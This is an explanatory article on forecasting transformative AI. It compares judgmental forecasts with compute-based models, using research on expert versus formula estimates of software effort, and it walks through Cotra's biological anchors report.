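# Judgmental Forecasts and Compute-Based Models for Predicting Transformative AI

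## Two ways to forecast advanced AI

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or have some large effect on the world. Governments, companies and charities use them to decide what to start now and what can wait. Forecasters arrive at them in two ways. Some weigh everything they know and name a date or a probability. Others build a formal model. Typically, the model projects how much computing power developers will have for training AI systems and gives the year when that will reach the estimated amount needed for an advanced system. The results have differed by decades, both between the two approaches and between models.

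Software engineers have faced a small-scale version of this choice since at least the 1960s. Before a project starts, somebody has to estimate how many hours of work it will take, using either an experienced developer's judgment or a formula. Researchers have compared the two methods for decades, and the way they distinguish them also applies to AI forecasting.

### Judgment and model

Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, sorted estimates by their final "quantification step", which turns an understanding of the problem into a number. An estimate is judgmental if a person reaches the number by intuition, no matter how much data they consulted. It is model-based if a formula or program computes the number, even if people guessed every input. Jørgensen classified a merger of two or more finished estimates as a combination, and recorded whether a person or a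 formula merged them.

The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't settle how much a model relies on judgment. Jørgensen gave the example of a rule of thumb that a "small" program module of "high" complexity takes about 30 hours of work. Nobody knows the module's size or complexity precisely before the work begins, so an expert has to judge both, and if the expert is too optimistic, the model's estimate will be too low.

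Models of AI progress have the same weakness on a larger scale. The AI Futures Model, a prominent one, has 33 parameters, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Changing one of them, which sets whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, could move the model's date for one milestone from 2028 to 2049. People who follow the field disagree strongly about that setting. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which built the model, described the procedure in August 2026: "I just made guesses about the parameters and then we calculated the results." Under Jørgensen's rule, the result is a model-based forecast.

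Models also influence judgmental forecasters. In a review of influential forecasts of advanced AI, the research group Epoch AI observed that judgmental forecasters may already have taken the models into account, so their numbers are closer to "all-things-considered" views. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, the public question *When will the first general AI system be devised* lists the AI Futures Project's latest update among its key factors. Agreement between a crowd and a model may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

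Forecasts made by AI systems fit neither label well. A program produces the forecast, but its process is about as hard to inspect as a person's intuition. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reported that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on conventional questions.

### Which event, exactly?

Transformative AI (TAI) means AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, so a highly capable system that nobody uses would not count. Some surveys make this definition measurable by asking in which year world output will grow by more than 15%.

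Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all the cognitive work people do. That wording is too loose to settle a bet, and forecasters have tightened it in different ways:

- Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with strong records, asked when a system could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try in good faith to unmask the machine, against a human in the top 5% who can consult experts.
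- In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.
- Metaculus uses four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises this definition from both sides. It is too strict because robotics lags behind, and too lax because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight.

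A system could pass Samotsvety's test and still be far too expensive to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, so comparing two "AGI" dates without reading the definitions is risky.

Other milestones are narrower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. A still later one is AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

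Forecasters disagree about how quickly one milestone leads to the next. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that evidence of faster AI research is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait often think that reaching the final milestone depends on things like collecting data in other fields, so a speed-up inside an AI company gives them no reason to change their minds.

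Compute-based models estimate the year when a developer could first afford the training computation that the modeller thinks advanced AI needs. The AI itself could arrive later, because training takes time and developers may still lack the right data or algorithms. It could also arrive earlier, if the modeller overestimated the computation required.

Forecasters need extra judgment to turn an affordability date into an arrival date, and it helps to write that judgment down. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the computation is affordable by 2035. The forecaster puts the chance that the AI exists by then at 70% if the computation is affordable and 10% if it is not, since the estimated requirement may be too high. The overall chance that the AI exists by 2035 is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46%.

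### Reading a forecast as a curve

A full forecast gives the probability, for every year, that the event will have happened by then. The median is the year by which the probability reaches 50%, and the 10% and 90% points mark an early and a late arrival. In Epoch AI's review, the biological anchors model, which uses the brain and evolution to estimate the computation needed for advanced AI, had a median of 2052, a 10% point of 2031, and a 90% point after 2100.

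These curves are usually lopsided. In the Metaculus forecast of October 2022, the median was 2039, the 10% point was 14 years earlier, in 2025, and the 90% point was 154 years later, in 2193. The median alone doesn't show this, and somebody preparing for an early arrival needs the 10% point more.

Some median forecasts are conditional, and removing the condition changes the median year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median arrival year of 2050. (The question counted AGI as having arrived once more than half the panel agreed that it had.) The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional 75% point was 2065,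 so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the unconditional median at about 2057, some seven years later than the conditional one. This estimate is rough because each survey figure is itself a median over many people.

Odds express a probability as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 80% is odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, in this case 4/5, or 80%. Differences near 0% and 100% are easier to see in odds than in percentages. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by only about 4%. Some methods of averaging forecasts use odds for this reason.

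### Training computation and effective compute

Developers measure the computation used to train an AI system in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. This amount grows when companies spend more and when chips get cheaper. Algorithms also improve, so a later system can match an earlier one with less computation. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year.

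Suppose the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP in the base year and 10^27 FLOP four years later. If algorithms became 30% more efficient each year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.3^4, or about 2.9, over the four years, and effective compute would reach 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, it would grow by a factor of 3^4, or 81, and effective compute would reach 8.1 × 10^28 FLOP. If advanced AI required 5 × 10^28 FLOP with base-year algorithms, developers would reach that level after about 3.7 years with efficiency tripling annually, or about 7.4 years with 30% annual gains, assuming training compute kept growing at the same pace.

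The two rates come from estimates of algorithmic progress. Two well-known compute-based models used 30% a year, but a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes Scott Alexander as putting the actual rate at 200%, which means tripling each year.

Effective compute is less precise than it looks because it depends on how ability is measured. A new algorithm that needs a third of the computation to reach the same ability on one measure may need a different fraction on another. The AI Futures Project, whose model relies on the concept, conceded in August 2026 that treating training computation as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

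### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In Epoch AI's review, biological anchors gave an 8% chance of arrival by 2030, and Samotsvety gave 28%. If both had referred to the same event and it happened in time, the squared error would be 0.92², or about 0.85, for biological anchors and 0.72², or about 0.52, for Samotsvety. If it did not happen, the errors would be about 0.006 and 0.08. Comparing forecasters takes average scores over many questions, because even a sensible forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to something that then happens.

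The score also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by answering 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 by answering 90% to sound decisive.

Nobody can yet score an AI timeline forecast for 2050, so forecasters' track records come from questions that resolve within months or a few years. 80,000 Hours points out that skill at those questions may not transfer to unprecedented events that are decades away.

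### Why the choice of method matters

Someone who went looking for a date in early 2023 would have found these, all from Epoch AI's review:

| Forecast | Kind | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Judgment | 2025 | 2039 | 2193 |
| Samotsvety | Judgment | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |
| Biological anchors | Model | 2031 | 2052 | after 2100 |
| Semi-informative priors | Model | 2044 | after 2100 | after 2100 |

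Epoch AI filled in some of these points by fitting curves to the published numbers, and not all the forecasts define the event the same way. Even so, the spread is too wide to plan with. A training programme for safety researchers that takes twenty years to produce results would be late under the forecast in the first row and early under the one in the last. Relying only on models doesn't help much, since the medians of the two models in the table are more than 48 years apart. Biological anchors extrapolates trends in computation. Semi-informative priors leaves out most of that detail, treats the history of AI research as a series of failed trials, and estimates the probability that the next trial will succeed.

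These figures are old, and forecasts have changed a great deal since. In February 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of AGI by 2033 at 50%, according to 80,000 Hours. In early December 2026, the Metaculus estimate was 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a model to obtain a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, a figure they derived from METR's estimates of progress at the AI company Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Simpler extrapolations in the same post give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

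The Metaculus question requires robotics and a public announcement, while the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The three years between February 2027 and April 2030 therefore do not measure how much the model and the crowd disagree. Forecasters do also disagree. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the recent shift towards earlier dates is broadly right, but he puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*).

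A forecaster given numbers like these has to answer several questions in the right order, because a mistake in an early answer makes the later ones unreliable.

1. What is the event, and how would an outsider know that it had happened?
2. Does the forecast carry a condition, such as no deliberate slowdown or arrival before 2100?
3. What curve does a formal model give for that event, and which of its inputs did somebody guess?
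4. What do well-chosen people say, and had they already seen the model?
5. For this event and this time span, which of the two has the better claim to trust?
6. If both deserve some weight, how much should each get, and should the average use probabilities or odds?
7. What do the forecaster and the evidence know that the combined number leaves out, and how far should that move it?
8. Which results over the next year would show that the forecast was wrong?

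## Experts and formal models in software effort estimation

Researchers who compared experts with formal models on software projects had good reason to expect the models to do better. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical rule, and in every one the rule did at least as well. By 1986 there were nearly 90 such comparisons, on subjects from football games to liver disease, and barely half a dozen showed even a slight advantage for the expert. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed 136 studies and found the rule equal or superior in almost all of them.

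Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that statistical rules were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average in studies of health and behaviour. The rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half of them, a clinic would have gained little or no accuracy by switching to the rule.

In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl attributed the pattern to two weaknesses of human judges. People can reach different answers from the same inputs, which a fixed rule never does. They also seldom get clear feedback on which clues predict the outcome, so they weight evidence badly. A rule fitted to past cases weights each clue by how well it has predicted the outcome.

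Software developers' estimates can be inconsistent and swayed by wording. *Human judgment in planning and estimation of software projects*, a set of slides from Simula, the Norwegian laboratory where Jørgensen worked, describes experiments that show both problems. Developers who estimated the same task twice, a month apart, typically gave figures that differed by about 50%. In another experiment, 65 professionals received nearly the same specification, but the job was called a "minor extension" for some, an "extension" for others and "new functionality" for the rest. Their median estimates were 40, 50 and 80 hours, respectively.

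Formal models have limits too, since they can't use facts they have no input for. Suppose a formula predicts from past habits that somebody will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that this person broke a leg yesterday should ignore the formula. Forecasters call such a rare but decisive fact a "broken leg" cue. In software, the cue might be that one of the developers has just solved a very similar task elsewhere. Extra knowledge doesn't always help, though, since someone who spots the broken leg may also react to irrelevant details.

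Jørgensen gave two reasons why the medical result might not carry over to software. The first is that biological relationships are fairly stable, while programming tools, methods and products keep changing. The second is that experts and models work from different information on a real project, whereas Dawes, Faust and Meehl had said that a fair comparison gives both the same information. The expert reads the requirements and talks to the client, while the model uses a handful of numbers. Adding everything the expert knows to the model isn't practical because, with few past projects to learn from, a model with many variables fits chance features of those projects (overfitting).

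### How an effort model works

Many effort models have this form:

effort = a × size^b × adjustment factor

Size is often a count of "function points", which measure how much the client wants the software to do. The modeller estimates *a* and *b* from past projects. If the exponent *b* is above 1, effort grows faster than size. The adjustment factor covers things like complexity and the team's skill and tools.

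In Simula's worked example, *a* is 2.5, *b* is 1.3, the project has 100 function points and the adjustment factor is 2.0. Since 100^1.3 is about 398, the estimate is 2.5 × 398 × 2.0, or roughly 2,000 hours. An estimator who judged the size at 80 function points would get about 1,490 hours, a quarter less. One who kept the size at 100 but used an exponent of 1.1 would get only about 790 hours. A company that borrows its exponent from other companies' projects can therefore get a badly wrong estimate even if it measures the size of its own project accurately.

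Local fitting means estimating such numbers from data on the setting where the model will be used. Jørgensen distinguished three degrees of it. A standard formula makes only standard adjustments, such as adding 20% when a team uses a development method for the first time. A partly fitted model uses the formula with the organisation's own productivity. A fully fitted model is derived entirely from past projects in that organisation or similar ones.

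Most of the studies measure accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error. The error for each project is the size of the gap between estimated and actual effort, as a percentage of actual effort, and the score is the mean over all projects. If a project that took 1,000 hours was estimated at 700 and one that took 500 hours was estimated at 600, the errors are 30% and 20%, and the score is 25%. Only overestimates can produce errors above 100%, so a score of several hundred per cent means that some estimates were far too high.

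### The 2007 review

Jørgensen found 17 papers that compared experts with models and dropped one that did not properly explain how its estimates were made. The experts had the lower average error in ten of the remaining 16 studies, and the models did in six. If each were equally likely to win a comparison, experts would win ten or more about 23% of the time, so the count doesn't show that experts are better. But it is very different from Meehl's results, where experts hardly ever won.

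Counting studies gives one with 14 observations the same weight as one with 140. Jørgensen therefore also averaged the errors in the twelve studies that reported percentages, weighting each study by its number of observations. The average error was 99% for experts and 107% for models. Without one laboratory study, both averages were 78%. Even that is far above the 30–40% typical on real projects, because estimators in a few large laboratory studies lacked most of the information they normally have.

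A laboratory study by Vicinanza and colleagues (1991) shows how fragile averages of estimation error are. Five professionals, each with at least ten years' experience and a reputation for accuracy, estimated the effort for ten finished projects. Their average errors were 32%, 66%, 141%, 146% and 1,107%. Two standard formulas, Function Points and Cocomo, had errors of 107% and 758%. The study counts as favoring experts because their average error was lower than the models', although three of the five did worse than Function Points. The best expert had the most experience with similar projects and compared each new project with one he or she remembered. The worst expert's background was in military software.

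Six studies used real settings, though one of these followed student projects. Three favoured experts, three favoured models, and none reported a large difference.

Jørgensen also tested whether models had been less accurate because their users adjusted the inputs to match their own intuition. In eight studies the users had little or no chance to do this, and experts were still more accurate in five. In a second set of eight, which overlapped with the first, researchers tested models they had built themselves and had an interest in seeing succeed, and experts were again more accurate in five.

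Only two studies reported enough data to compare individual experts with the models. In both, the best expert was more accurate than the best model, and the worst expert was less accurate than every model. However, the best model was more accurate than the average expert in seven of the eight studies that allowed that comparison. A company that can tell in advance which model will be most accurate should probably use it, unless it can also tell which of its experts will be.

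It is hard to know beforehand which developer or which estimation method will be more accurate. Among twenty experienced developers with similar backgrounds, the correlation between past and future accuracy was 0.40. Guessing from past errors which of two developers would be more overoptimistic was correct 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MacDonell and Shepperd (2003) looked for rules to select the most accurate method for a given task and found none.

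Whether experts or models appear to perform better also depends on how the reviewer classifies the studies. In Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004), five studies favored experts, five favored models and five found no difference. Two of the studies counted for models in the 2004 review were counted for experts in the 2007 review. In both studies, one model had beaten the experts while others had lost to them. The 2004 review gave weight to the winning model, while the 2007 review averaged over all the models tested.

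### When experts win and when models do

Local fitting has the clearest connection with success. Jørgensen sorted the results by how closely each model was fitted to the organisation using it. Some studies tested several models and appear more than once:

| Type of model | Expert more accurate | Model more accurate | Mixed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly fitted | 1 | 2 | 0 |
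| Fully fitted | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The review's own appendix supports only three of the four wins in the bottom row, so the pattern is weaker than it looks.

Better evidence comes from three studies that compared more closely fitted models with less closely fitted ones on the same projects. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (1992), a model of how one expert reasoned from past projects had an error of 53%, compared with 103% and 619% for two standard formulas. Atkinson and Shepperd (1994) built three models that based estimates on similar past projects in one company. These models had errors of 8%, 50% and 68%, compared with 99% for Function Points. Niessink and van Vliet (1997) found an error of 40% for a similar approach and 71% for the best version of a partly fitted formula.

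Some of that advantage is artificial, because in the last two studies the closely fitted models could learn from projects that finished *after* the one they were estimating. Niessink and van Vliet's software also tried several versions and kept the most accurate.

The one standard formula that beat experts, with an error of 23% against their 34%, was derived from projects much like those in the test. Data from similar projects may therefore matter more than data from the same company. Jørgensen's earlier review also cites two studies in which data pooled from many organisations worked as well as a single organisation's own.

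The benefit of contextual information, which is relevant knowledge that the experts have and the model lacks, is harder to assess. Experts were more accurate than the model in seven of the twelve studies where they had such information, but also in three of the four where both had the same information. Jørgensen relied instead on the size of the errors. Experts' estimates were off by an average of 157% when they saw only the model's inputs and 36% when they knew more, so context appears to help a great deal.

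The models' errors fell just as sharply, though, from an average of roughly 225% in the first group of studies to roughly 30% in the second, based on the percentages in the appendix. The models gained no contextual information, so most of the fall must have another cause, probably that the laboratory tasks were harder or stranger. Research on business forecasting is better evidence that context matters. Several studies found that judgment beat statistical models when forecasters had a lot of relevant knowledge that wasn't in the data. Another found that the models did better when the extra information was irrelevant.

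We would also expect experts to have an advantage when conditions are changing, but the evidence is mixed. Sanders and Ritzman (1991), studying business forecasts, found that judgment did better in unstable periods and models did better in stable ones. In most of the studies in Jørgensen's 2004 review, however, models did better when uncertainty was high. He explained the difference by whether the model's past data contain the same kind of uncertainty. A model can handle highly varied projects if its data are similarly varied, but it is likely to fail on a project of a new type or one much larger than any in its data. A later section covers whether AI progress is such a case.

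Models seem most useful where people have a motive for optimism. Simula's slides describe an experiment in which 46 companies were paid to estimate the same five projects, knowing they would not get the development work. For one project, some companies received a specification that mentioned a preliminary budget worth about 100 hours, with a note that it was not based on any knowledge of the cost. Their median estimate was 724 hours, compared with 956 for the others. On another project, learning that the client wanted the work done in three weeks lowered the median estimate from 214 hours to 142, although a rush should, if anything, increase the work.

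Field evidence on large overruns fits this account, but there isn't much of it. In one company's 26 projects, every error above 30% came from expert judgment. In a Dutch survey, none of the 21 very large projects at organisations using models overran by more than 100%, compared with 9.5% at organisations relying more on experts. If the true rate were 9.5% everywhere, there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing no such overruns in 21 projects. In the same survey, organisations relying on experts had more projects with small overruns at every project size.

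### Four attempts to combine them

If experts and models make different mistakes, combining them should help. Four of the studies in Jørgensen's review tried it.

Kusters and colleagues (1990) asked 14 project leaders to estimate the effort for a project that had actually taken eight person-months. The leaders first worked from the project's specification, then ran two commercial models, and then settled on a figure in light of all three results. Their mean initial estimate was 28.4 person-months, the models gave 27.7 and 48.5, and the final figure was 27.7, which matched the better model and slightly improved on unaided judgment. All of these estimates were more than three times the actual effort, and combining them couldn't remove the error they shared.

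Myrtveit and Stensrud (1999) had 68 professionals estimate one project each, first unaided and then with a model's output. Their unaided estimates missed by 243%. A model that looked for similar past projects missed by 154%, and experts who saw its output missed by 126%. A regression model missed by 127%, and experts who saw its output missed by 136%. Experts therefore did better than the first model alone but slightly worse than the second. Jørgensen summarised this in 2004 as models doing as well as the combination or better, but in 2007 he counted it as a success for combining. Both readings are defensible. Experts clearly did far better with a model than without one, yet on average they believed that combining had brought no benefit.

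In the third study, combining estimates did not help. Kitchenham and colleagues (2002) followed 145 maintenance projects at one company, where some estimates came from an expert and others from averaging two or more methods. The experts' estimates were off by 25% and the averages by 27%. The simplest projects may have gone to the experts alone, which would make the experts look more accurate than they are. A formula that the researchers fitted afterwards was off by 44%.

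MacDonell and Shepperd (2003) took a simple average of expert judgment and two locally fitted models. They tested it on two sets of 26 tasks and added up the errors in hours:

| Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 214 | 226 |
| Regression | 241 | 223 |
| Case-based model | 254 | 360 |
| Experts | 296 | 410 |

The average had the lowest error on the first set, and on the second its error was at most three hours higher than the regression model's. Over both sets, its total error was about 5% lower than the regression model's. The average did well even though the experts were the least accurate on both sets, because when one method was far off, another was usually closer.

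Jørgensen concluded that combinations of expert and model estimates roughly match the best single method. Another abstract of the review, Jørgensen's *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort* (2007), counts five studies of such combinations, and in all of them the combination did similarly to or better than both experts and models. However, *State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation* (2014), a survey and literature review, found that simply combining expert and data-based estimates typically brought no significant improvement over experts alone. Matching the best method is still valuable to a company that doesn't know which one that will be, but a company with a proven estimator may gain nothing from combining.

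### What could have distorted the results

Sixteen studies are too few to separate the effects of fitting, expertise, information and project type, and none of the researchers designed their study to do so. Most researchers also did not describe how the experts worked, so a hasty guess and a careful estimate built from a checklist both counted as expert judgment.

In real companies, people often use different methods for different projects. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) compared estimates for 18 projects and found an error of 7% for a model and 18% for experts. But estimators at that company never used the model when they lacked experience of similar projects, so experts estimated the difficult ones. Among projects where the estimator did have such experience, the error was 7% for the model and 10% for experts. No other field study in the review corrected for this, and some may understate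 how well experts do.

Other biases favour the experts. A developer who has promised to finish in 100 hours may drop features or work harder to keep the promise, so the estimate is accurate partly because it influenced the work. A formula that a researcher runs years later has no such influence. However, several laboratory studies favoured the models by giving them the actual size of the finished software, which nobody knows at the start of a project. There is no good way to work out the net effect of these biases.

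### Jørgensen against Boehm

In 2009 a software magazine asked Jørgensen to debate Barry Boehm, who had led the development of Cocomo. Both favoured combining methods in practice but agreed to take opposite sides. Their exchange, *Software Development Effort Estimation*, focuses more on where companies and researchers should put their effort than on which method had won.

Jørgensen wanted research effort to go into improving judgment. Models had been researched and promoted for more than 40 years, yet few companies used them. Only 15% of journal papers on effort estimation had analysed judgment at all. The experts in the review had mostly worked without much structure, so checklists and organised group discussion could still improve their estimates.

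His best argument was that some important facts will never fit in a general formula, because a formula has to describe what projects have in common. For example, an expert who knows that the project leader and the best programmer are in serious conflict can allow for it. A model could include the conflict only if somebody judged how much it would slow the work, and the result would then depend mainly on that judgment.

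Boehm replied that the leading models already include ratings of how well a team communicates and cooperates. He also thought that the experts' ten wins in 16 studies were weak evidence, since the studies might not represent ordinary practice. If most companies rely on experts, the industry's record reflects poorly on expert judgment, since one analysis of 50 completed projects found only four with estimates within 10% of the outcome. Boehm added that some models had been judged unfairly because organisations count lines of code and working hours differently. He and his colleagues had once found threefold differences between an evaluator's data and data that followed Cocomo's definitions.

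The strongest argument on Boehm's side was that an expert can give way when a client or manager wants a lower number, while a model's estimate falls only if somebody goes on record as changing the project's size or one of the ratings. Jørgensen correctly answered that people choose those inputs and can skew them under pressure. Simula's slides describe an estimator who feels that 40 hours is too much and reclassifies a few "medium" tasks as "simple" until the model gives 30. With a model, though, a colleague can at least see which rating changed and ask why.

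They also disagreed about how complex a model should be. Boehm noted that Cocomo's basic version came within a factor of 1.3 of the actual effort on 29% of the 63 projects in its database, while a version with 15 more inputs did so on 78%. Cocomo was built from those same projects, so its fit to them is little evidence of how well it would predict new ones. Jørgensen countered that simple models usually predict as well as advanced ones, which are more likely to overfit old or unrepresentative data.

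Boehm's closing advice, which holds whoever was right, was to use both models and experts, keep the estimates, compare them with the results and correct whichever source had become inaccurate. Many organisations throw their estimates away once a project overruns, but the most successful ones he had seen followed this practice. He had once expected it to make estimates steadily better, but gave up that idea because software changes too quickly.

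### Ranges that are too narrow

Since single-number estimates are often wrong, estimators may also give a range. Jørgensen cites evidence that ranges meant to contain the actual effort 90% of the time contain it only 60–70% of the time. According to Simula, the most confident estimators are typically the most overoptimistic.

Jørgensen (2014), in *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation*, recommends basing an estimate's range on past errors rather than on a feeling of certainty. If a team has records of twenty projects, it can divide actual effort by estimated effort for each one, then drop the lowest and highest ratios. The remaining eighteen, or 90%, might run from 0.8 to 1.9, so a new estimate of 1,000 hours would get a range of 800 to 1,900 hours. Twenty projects give only a rough range, and the method assumes that the next project resembles the earlier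 ones.

### Comparisons since 2007

Later research has not clearly overturned the 2007 result. In the 2014 article, Jørgensen still found no best method and reported that overruns had stayed near 30% since the 1980s. He recommended using simple, locally fitted models together with experts. In 2016, Sarro, Petrozziello and Harman proposed an "evolutionary" method, which combines and selects candidate models, and noted that no earlier model of that kind had matched human experts.

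Companies were also slow to change their estimation methods. *State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation* reported that nine in ten surveyed companies relied on human judgment. *Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2022) cites a survey of 14 literature reviews that found companies still preferred experts, even as research on machine learning grew. This preference isn't evidence that experts are more accurate, since people often resist replacing their judgment with a rule that does better.

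Some researchers now use machine learning to correct experts' estimates. In *Learning From Mistakes*, Sarro, Moussa and colleagues (2021) found that estimators' errors are predictable enough for a program to learn from them, and proposed using these predictions to support estimators without replacing them. The approach addresses experts' inconsistency and bias while still using their knowledge of the project.

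The newest work uses language models, mostly to estimate something other than hours. Many software teams size their tasks in "story points", a rough measure of effort and complexity that they often agree on in a group exercise called planning poker. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested several language models on 16 projects. Estimates from models with no extra training correlated moderately with the teams' figures. The more capable models did best when they were also given examples the team had already scored, which is a form of local fitting.

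These results can't show whether the models are better than experts, because the correct answer in such a test is the number the team chose. A model that always matched the team would get a perfect score and repeat all of the team's mistakes. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026), which has a language model look up similar past tasks before answering, aims mainly to save developers' time. Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025), in *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, built programs that discuss estimates with developers until they agree. Practitioners liked working with these programs, but that doesn't measure the accuracy of the estimates.

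Language models could still change the balance between experts and formal models, because they can take in written requirements and notes from client meetings. In 2007 Jørgensen considered it scarcely practical to give a model this text, and saw access to it as one of the experts' natural advantages. The 2026 tests on 16 projects used only task titles and descriptions, and the researchers suggest adding developers' comments and past code changes. A fair comparison would have experts and language models estimate the same new projects before work begins, then score both against the hours the work took.

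## Forecasting from biological anchors, and where the forecast went wrong

A compute-based forecast of advanced AI resembles an effort model for software. The forecaster estimates how much computation training will take, and then how fast developers are approaching that amount. No developer has ever trained such a system, so forecasters have no past projects on which to base the first estimate. Some have instead based it on the human brain, the one system that certainly has general intelligence.

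In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's operations per second to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach and each predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

Those forecasts compared the speed of computers with the speed of the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to *train* an AI with the brain's abilities. Her draft report's median forecast was about 2050, which now looks about twenty years too late. She published nearly every step, so later writers could work out which inputs were wrong.

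### How much computation would training take?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020, and then the year somebody could afford it. The first estimate uses six hypotheses, or anchors. One starts from the computation in a human lifetime and one from the computation in evolution. The other four start from the brain's processing rate, and one of these also uses the size of the genome.

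The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP per second, which over 32 years (about 10^9 seconds) comes to about 10^24 FLOP. She centred her estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI roughly a thousand times higher. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), is that human-made things are usually much less efficient than their counterparts in nature.

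The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. Multiplying about 10^21 animals by 10^4 FLOP per second each and by 10^16 seconds gives 10^41 FLOP. People have sometimes treated this as an upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* argues that the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals evolved, which could be very large.

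The other four anchors use the brain's processing rate and a formula for how much training an AI of that size would need:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per trial × number of trials

Cotra assumed 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain, in case artificial designs are less efficient. The number of trials depends on how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, the AI has. She estimated 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, based on the ratio of computation to parameters in existing neural networks. Experiments suggested that the number of trials grows as the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8, so doubling the parameters requires about 1.7 times as many trials.

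Cotra called the seconds per trial the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the AI has made it better or worse. An AI that answers customer-service calls can learn mostly from whether each reply makes sense, so its horizon may be a few seconds. An AI that has to master new skills over months might need months of experience before anyone can tell whether a change helped. METR's time horizon is a different quantity, the length of task an AI can complete.

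If training takes 10^14 trials, a figure chosen here because it gives results close to Cotra's, a horizon of 30 seconds requires 10^16 × 30 × 10^14, or 3 × 10^31 FLOP. A horizon of about eight hours requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and one of about a year requires 3 × 10^37. Changing the horizon alone therefore changes the requirement by a factor of a million. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, so she used short, medium and long horizons as three separate anchors.

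The genome anchor uses the same formula with a horizon of years, but sets the AI's parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. With 400,000 times fewer parameters, the AI needs about 30,000 times fewer trials by the 0.8 rule, and the requirement falls to about 10^33 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
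| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^31 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^37 to 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

The table gives two medians where Cotra's text and Epoch AI's summary round differently. Epoch AI also lists the weights for short and long horizons as 15% and 20%, but the numbers here are from Cotra's text.

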